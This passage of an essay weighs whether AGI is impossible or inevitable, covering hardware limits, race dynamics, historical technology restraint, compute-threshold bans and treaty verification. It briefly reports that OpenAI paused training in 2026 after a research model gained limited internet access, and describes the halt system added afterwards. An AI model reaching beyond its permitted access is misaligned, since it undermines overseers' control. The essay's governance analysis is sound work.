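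Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that Landgrebe and Smith claim AGI is logically impossible but support this only with the limits of present methods. They write that complex systems do not suit "any known type of mathematical model", which leaves open the possibility that an unknown type would work. To rule that out, they cite the physicists Feynman and Heisenberg, who doubted that the necessary revolution in mathematics would ever happen. Rapaport contrasts this with the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this in every case, but Landgrebe and Smith offer no comparable proof. Even the textbook they cite on complex systems calls such systems algorithmic.

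He also doubts that a perfect model is necessary. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers are not that reliable. People have to act on incomplete knowledge of the world, because anyone who tried to take account of everything would be unable to act. Engineers also build systems that are beyond exact mathematical analysis. Landgrebe and Smith's own examples of such systems include steam engines and computers.

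The second step is probably the weakest, because reproducing the brain's abilities does not require predicting what any particular brain will do. Two doctors can be equally good without being able to predict each other's every thought. Human intelligence covers a range, and Rapaport argues that AGI only has to fall within it. He compares Landgrebe and Smith to people who believe that the moon can be reached only by ladder and that no ladder is long enough.

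Landgrebe and Smith's prediction about language has failed. They thought nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a network to respond appropriately throughout any conversation. Developers have since trained such networks on ordinary text, without a mathematical theory of conversation. These networks also use many thousands of earlier words, not just the last one or two. They still make mistakes, and robots do badly in unfamiliar surroundings, as Landgrebe and Smith could point out. But people also make mistakes, so the argument needs a standard that people can meet.

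Rapaport was also too cautious in places. In 2023 he thought programs like ChatGPT could not really reason or plan, and that developers would probably have to combine them with hand-written systems for common sense. Reasoning models have since gained much of the ability to reason and plan through more training.

### Whether brains compute at all

Landgrebe and Smith also hold that the brain is not a computer, or a machine of any kind. Many philosophers and neuroscientists agree that it is not a computer, since neurons do not obviously follow a program or manipulate symbols. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini defends a broader notion of computation, under which the brain is a mechanism that computes, though not a digital computer.

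A computer might produce the same answers, plans and decisions as a brain even if the brain does not itself compute, so the dispute matters less for AGI than it seems to. Computers can already predict the orbits of planets, which do not calculate their own paths. The usual objection is that a simulation is not the real thing, since a simulated storm gets no one wet. This objection does not apply to calculation, because a simulated calculation still gives the right answer. Rapaport argues that the same is true of cognition in general, because cognition processes information.

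The view that the brain does not compute threatens premise 1 only if it includes the stronger claim that no computer could even approximate what the brain does. Penrose makes a claim of this kind. Guerzhoy classes the weaker view as a "category error" argument and finds that it is hard to express formally. No test result could count against it, since a critic can accept everything an AI system does and still deny that it thinks. The weaker view may matter to whether machines can be conscious or understand anything, but it gives no reason to expect that they will fail at a task.

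### Limits on computer hardware

In December 2025 Tim Dettmers, a researcher known for making AI models run on less memory, published *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, which raises a different kind of objection, based on the physical reality of computing. He thinks discussion of AGI suffers because people treat it as a philosophical thought experiment and forget that "computation is physical" (quoted by the blogger nicoappel in *Quoting Tim Dettmers*, 2025). A useful computation has to bring data together as well as operate on it. Moving data takes time and energy, and Dettmers argues that both grow quadratically, so doubling the scale quadruples them. If chips have almost stopped improving, developers can make further progress only by spending far more.

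Other evidence supports part of this. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* reports that the trend has already stalled by some measures and will soon meet physical limits by others. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* studied 1,948 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021, and found that the size and number of their components explained almost all of the improvement in performance. Its model predicts that progress will stop at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 32-bit numbers between about 2027 and 2035, when transistors can shrink no further. Some recent gains also came from moving from 32-bit numbers to 16, 8 and now 4 bits. This source of gains will soon run out, because only two more halvings are possible before numbers reach 1 bit.

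The best reply came a week later from Dan Fu, who leads Together AI's work on kernels, the low-level routines that run on AI chips. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Fu argues that developers waste much of the hardware they already have, and that designing software and chips together could bring the next tenfold gain. He says state-of-the-art training often achieves only about 20% of what the hardware could do, according to Plushcap's *Research POV*. Perfect use would therefore yield a fivefold gain at most, so the rest of a tenfold gain would have to come from better chips or number formats that need less computation. Together AI has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells this kind of efficiency, though that doesn't make the figure wrong.

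Developers can also work around a limit on each chip by using more chips, as they have done by building larger data centres, so the limit becomes economic rather than physical. Even if chips stopped improving and budgets stopped growing, algorithmic progress would continue. At threefold a year, effective compute would take about two years to grow tenfold, compared with one year at the recent combined rate. At twofold a year, it would take a little over three. Algorithmic progress might also slow, because researchers need computing power for their experiments, but a slowdown of this size would delay AGI without preventing it.

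Hardware has already passed most estimates of the compute needed to run a brain, so Dettmers's argument matters more for training compute and cost. Nobody knows how much compute training AGI will take, but if it takes a thousand times more than today's largest training runs, the end of cheap hardware gains could put AGI beyond any company's budget for decades.

In the year after Dettmers wrote, AI improved quickly, and METR's time horizons kept doubling every few months. That is poor evidence against him, since data centres planned years earlier were still opening, and a limit on chips would take time to show. A better test will come around 2030, if spending can no longer grow as it has. But his title is stronger than his argument supports. The brain runs on 20 watts, so human intelligence is physically possible with very little energy, and the limits he describes apply to the chips people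 now know how to make.

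## Whether people could decline to build it

Premise 5 holds that somebody will build human-level AI once it is feasible. This is a claim about what people will do, so estimates of the computing power of brains and chips can't settle it. It also matters whether opponents of AGI would have to delay it, prevent it for a limited period, such as during a thirty-year ban, or prevent it permanently.

### Profit and rivalry

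In 1998 Bostrom was fairly confident that people would choose to build superintelligence. Every step towards it would bring large economic gains, from better medicines to relief from boring or dangerous jobs, and armed forces would want it too. He also saw no natural stopping point where opponents could plausibly say "hither but not further". A ban would be hard to define because progress would come through a long series of small, profitable improvements.

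He limited this claim to development "up to human equivalence", where he thought these forces would easily overpower resistance. Beyond that point, he could imagine strong political opposition, because superintelligence might threaten human supremacy or survival. He still expected development to continue, since some people would not mind machines gradually displacing humans, and others would want profit or power too much to agree on a ban. He gave no evidence about how such a political fight would go.

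Rivalry is the other main reason to expect AGI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports growing agreement among AI's leading figures that progress may soon have to slow, but that no lab can risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither went ahead. Governments may face the same problem. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build it first.

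Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, doubts that the dilemma describes AI correctly. In her simple model, building costs a player 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. If anyone builds, there is also some chance that everything is destroyed and both players lose their 10 units. With a 50% chance of destruction, a player can expect:

| | The other builds | The other holds back |
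|---|---|---|
| Build | −6 | −1 |
| Hold back | −10 | 0 |

Each player now does best by copying the other. If both expect restraint, neither has a reason to break it.

The result depends on the chance of destruction, p. Building alone has an average payoff of 9 − 20p, so it beats mutual restraint only if p is below 45%. If the other side builds anyway, building is worth −1 − 10p and holding back is worth −10, so building is better until p reaches 90%. Below 45%, the game is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, and above 90% neither side should build.

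Many experts put the risk of extinction at around 10%, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). At that risk, Grace's payoffs would still give a prisoner's dilemma. But she made the payoffs up, and in them destruction is no worse than losing the race. If destruction is a loss of 100 units instead of 10, building alone stops being worthwhile at a risk of about 8%. So two governments could accept the same 10% estimate and still disagree about whether to race, if only one of them thinks defeat by a rival is nearly as bad as extinction.

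### Borretti's case against inevitability

Borretti argues in *On Inevitability* that AI development is too centralised to be unstoppable. Two companies in one city lead the field, and each small advance costs them hundreds of billions of dollars. The few people able to make these advances keep moving between companies, and the companies have little political power to resist regulation. Nuclear weapons once looked much harder to contain. Sweden, Switzerland and Indonesia all wanted them, and even a country as poor as North Korea managed to build them.

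The essay also answers the argument that people will build superintelligence for profit. People would not enjoy the wealth it created if they lost control of it, and rich societies already give up a great deal of wealth out of caution, for instance by making nuclear power plants and even houses very hard to build. It also argues that China's leaders have as much reason as anyone to avoid a catastrophe, and that they can understand the danger if Americans can.

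The point about cost is strong, because a project that needs a data centre the size of Colossus 2 cannot be hidden, and a government can find its owners and order them to stop. But Borretti counts too few competitors. Google also has one of the strongest public models, and Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, only about three months behind the best closed ones. Stopping two American companies would therefore not stop the field for long, although their rivals might advance more slowly without them to learn from.

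The companies' political weakness may not last either. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, expects them to gain power as they grow, and notes that they already lobby against regulation. Borretti's answer about China also works only if both governments think building superintelligence would be disastrous. Amodei believes AI can be built safely, and someone who agrees with him still has a reason to race.

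### Technologies that people held back

Grace points out that people leave most possible technologies undeveloped, including some valuable ones. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans a year and no one was trying to stop penicillin. She concludes that economic forces are weaker than people tend to think.

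Restraint may also be more common than it looks, because people remember weapons that were built much more easily than weapons that were only planned. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, collects dozens of forgotten cases, including nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological weapons and a Soviet version of the internet. Many are weak evidence about AI, because their backers gave up over cost or bureaucratic infighting rather than danger. Four better-known cases allow a closer comparison.

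**Recombinant DNA.** In July 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because these might create dangerous microbes. Researchers complied until February 1975, when scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules that let most of the work resume. The US National Institutes of Health turned these into formal guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as the feared accidents did not happen. In 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by engineered bacteria.

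The moratorium lasted about seven months. Scientists enforced it through reputation, and funding agencies later enforced the guidelines through grants. The case most resembles AI in that the researchers raised the alarm themselves. But the biologists were a small community with little money at stake, and they agreed to wait for safety rules, not to give up the technology.

Many countries banned human reproductive cloning after Scottish researchers announced in February 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Britain did so in 2001, and the United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning in 2005. Almost thirty years after Dolly, nobody has produced a confirmed human clone, even though Chinese researchers reported cloning monkeys in 2018.

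National laws, medical licensing and widespread disgust have enforced the restraint on human cloning without a binding global treaty. Grace observes that countries also held back from genetically modifying people, although doing so might have made those countries more competitive. After a Chinese scientist announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin babies, a Chinese court sent him to prison. The restraint on cloning is the most lasting of the four cases, but cloning was also the easiest technology to refuse. A cloned child would give its makers no advantage over rivals for decades, if ever, while companies earn money from a better AI model within weeks.

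**Nuclear power.** Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum in 1987, and the country's last reactors closed in 1990. Germany shut its last ones in 2023. Elsewhere, regulation has slowed construction without forbidding it. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, reports that safety oversight made American plants about ten times more expensive to build. Plants had been getting cheaper as engineers gained experience, but around 1970 the trend reversed. With fewer plants under construction, engineers learned less about building them cheaply, which helped keep construction slow.

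Korzekwa thinks regulators could resist such large economic gains because people blame them for accidents but rarely credit them for approving something beneficial. The same incentives could work for AI, and a large data centre is about as easy to find as a power station. However, it is much harder to tell what a data centre is being used for, since training a new model can look like updating a search engine. A national ban may also be less effective for AGI than for nuclear power. Italy's ban did not need to stop France from building reactors, because the risk grows roughly with the number of plants, whereas a single AGI might be enough to put everyone at risk.

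**Nuclear weapons.** The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, and nine countries have nuclear weapons today. According to Verfassungsblog, governments started or considered between 31 and 38 weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. South Africa dismantled bombs it had already built. Inspections, sanctions, alliances and threats have kept the number of nuclear-armed countries low for more than fifty years. They have sometimes failed, as with North Korea, which left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

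This case is the best answer to the argument from rivalry, because governments gave up something with enormous military value. But the treaty limited how many countries would copy a weapon that already existed. Nobody prevented the first bomb, which the United States built during a war, partly because its scientists feared that Germany would build one first. Preventing AGI would mean stopping the first builder as well as later ones, and software is far easier to copy than a bomb.

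In 1946 the United States tried to avoid a nuclear arms race by proposing the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet Union rejected it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) draws the lesson that rivals will not accept a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Amodei's plan could meet the same objection, because he wants the United States to cooperate with China on AI safety while continuing to restrict its access to advanced chips.

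Verfassungsblog lists three features that helped past restraint: a long and uncertain development path with no profitable products along the way, a single institution in charge, and public aversion. In 2022, AI had none of these to the same degree. It now earns money at every stage and has several competing developers, but public aversion has grown.

### The halts of 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced AI models (Lawfare, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*). The models returned on 1 July.

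OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. When training resumed, the most advanced models no longer had live internet access, and a new central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

These events disprove the strongest version of the inevitability claim, that nobody has any control over AI development. A government department can evidently make a leading company withdraw its best models, and a company can stop its most important training runs and start them again. A lasting halt would require the same powers.

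These cases are poor evidence that anyone could sustain a halt. OpenAI's lasted eleven days, about a tenth of the time that METR's time horizons now take to double, so the company was at little risk of falling far behind its competitors. Its staff and investors could also expect work to resume once the company had fixed a particular fault. During a halt of several years, they would have to watch rivals overtake the company or trust that the rivals had stopped too. The June withdrawal applied to finished models at one company, which are much easier to restrict than research throughout the industry. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that voluntary measures will not be enough, because the economic and political rewards for breaking a loose agreement are too large.

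In March 2023 a public letter asked all laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and none of the leading ones did. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), an economic analysis, calls the letter premature in hindsight, since stronger models had done no significant harm and had taught people a lot about AI's benefits and dangers. The paper's model supports limiting the speed of development instead, because people cannot undo a technology, and going slowly lets them stop later if it turns out to be too dangerous.

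### Letters, bills and polls

Many people in the AI industry now want the option of slowing down. In June, Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to be able to slow or temporarily pause AI development, while OpenAI insisted that democratic governments must set the rules, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. On 28 July, AI company employees published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,200 had signed by the next day, according to Fortune (2026). The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They ask the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down in case that becomes necessary, but they do not ask for a slowdown now.

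In November Amodei went further and outlined a law with five elements, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, under which a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself. Such waits would delay AGI by months if developers have to go through several generations of models to reach it, but they aren't meant to prevent it.

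Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had objected to Amodei's earlier plan. He agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous and says that no part of AI's future is inevitable, but he does not think the company winning the race should help decide its speed.

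The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would do much more. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September, and it has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. Reason (2026) objects in its headline that the bill would "criminalize today's AI". The bill illustrates the lack of a stopping point that Bostrom describes. A ban on superintelligence alone might permit AGI and every other step towards it, but banning those steps as well means covering products that people already use.

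In an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said it was developing too slowly (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). In a September poll cited by Our World in Data, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, 2026). This is more opposition than Bostrom expected before AI reached human level. But someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may still want it to arrive, and the pollsters did not ask people what they would give up to stop it.

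### How limits on computing power wear away

Most serious plans for a lasting halt rely on controlling chips, because a country can hide a computer program much more easily than a large data centre. Inspectors would know where to start because, as Barnett notes, a few factories make virtually all advanced AI chips, and most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres.

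Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett also works, have drafted an international agreement on this basis, to be led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 used, and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. The agreement is meant to prevent superintelligence, but it would also stop developers before they reached AGI capable of automating AI research.

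Algorithmic progress would undermine these limits. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, then after five years:

- 3⁵ = 243
- 10²⁴ FLOP ÷ 243 ≈ 4 × 10²¹ FLOP

Training a model that had been right at the limit for a ban would then take too little compute to require even approval. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their peak 8-bit rate would take about two and a half years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, but less than four days to perform 4 × 10²¹.

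The time available depends heavily on the rate of progress. The two highest rates in this table are MIRI's estimates for catching up with existing abilities:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Fall over five years | Time for a 10²⁴ FLOP requirement to fall to 10²² |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 32-fold | 6.6 years |
| 3-fold | 243-fold | 4.2 years |
| 16-fold | About 1 million-fold | 1.7 years |
| 60-fold | About 780 million-fold | 1.1 years |

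The rate of catching up is the relevant measure for enforcing a fixed limit, but MIRI's rates seem unlikely to continue for five years under a ban. Developers achieved those rates while they were free to publish and experiment, and while small models could learn from steadily improving large ones.

A limit would last longer if AGI needs far more compute than 10²⁴ FLOP. Suppose it would take 10²⁸ FLOP with the methods available when the ban begins. If better methods cut that requirement threefold each year, it would take 8.4 years to fall to the banned level and another 4.2 to drop below the level that requires approval. Nobody knows how much compute AGI needs, so nobody can say how long a given limit would delay it.

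Governments could lower the limits every year, but they would have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt anyone could monitor these and think it would be wrong to try, so they also propose restricting research into better algorithms, although they call such restrictions "normally a bad idea". Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. These measures would work much less well once AI systems can do the research themselves.

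Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of progress at the usual rate. Inspectors might get no warning of another such invention.

### Why the timing of a ban matters

A ban would be much harder to enforce after somebody had trained an AGI. Barnett estimates that a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 graphics processors to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a single hard drive. No one knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. If the developer or a thief publishes the weights, no government can recall them.

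Open-weight models leave governments less time to react. If they stay about three months behind the best closed models, a government that waits for a company to announce AGI may have only a few months before anyone can download a similar system for free. Epoch AI measured a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity, so the time to react would depend on the ability in question.

Barnett rates some obstacles to a ban as reversible, such as company lobbying and governments' refusal to allow inspections. Better algorithms and published models are almost impossible to reverse. This suggests that governments could safely put off some of the political work but not the tracking of chips, which gets harder as more chips spread around the world.

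### Agreements between rivals

One country acting alone could not achieve much. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Catching up could take longer, because a follower has less and less left to copy once the leader stops. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a country six months behind initially gets 81% of its progress by learning from the leader, and it needs 12 months to catch up if the leader stops.

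For a joint pause, each side needs to know that it could detect cheating in time to respond. The United States and the Soviet Union managed this despite deep mutual distrust, agreeing to intrusive inspections of nuclear sites in the START treaty of 1991. Such arrangements can break down, as when Russia suspended its part in the successor treaty in 2023.

Gan adds a difficulty specific to AI. If both countries stop developing stronger models but keep adding chips, a country that cheats can catch up with and overtake the best existing models faster and faster. The other country has less time to respond, so monitoring has to become more thorough and expensive, until it costs more than the pause is worth to one of them. In Gan's example, with computing power doubling every six months, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to 31.8 months, and doubling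 it makes an agreement impossible from the start.

Those numbers come from assumed costs and benefits, so they don't predict when a real agreement would fail. They do show that a pause on training is unstable if chips keep accumulating. A five-year pause, which the AI Futures Project has proposed for 2035 to 2040, would allow computing power to double ten times, an increase of about a thousandfold. Negotiators could slow this growth by also limiting chip production, but that would cost industry much more.

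### Prevention for decades and for ever

A ban can be reliable enough to last for decades and still be almost certain to fail eventually. A ban with a 1% chance of failing each year has a 74% chance of lasting 30 years, a 37% chance of lasting a century and about a 0.004% chance of lasting a thousand years. To prevent AGI permanently, people would have to keep reducing the yearly risk towards zero while better algorithms and cheaper chips pushed it up. They might manage this if they came to regard building AGI as they now regard cloning a child, but taboos can weaken. Korzekwa describes how climate scientists avoided research on cooling the planet artificially until a prominent scientist published a paper on it in 2006. Within two years, the number of papers on the subject had grown more than twentyfold.

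Few people who want to stop AGI are asking for a permanent ban. Scher and colleagues want a ban that lasts until researchers can make superintelligence safe, which they think could take decades. Grace criticises treating a delay as worthless because it can't last for ever. Even a ban that is certain to fail eventually could give researchers and governments an extra thirty years.
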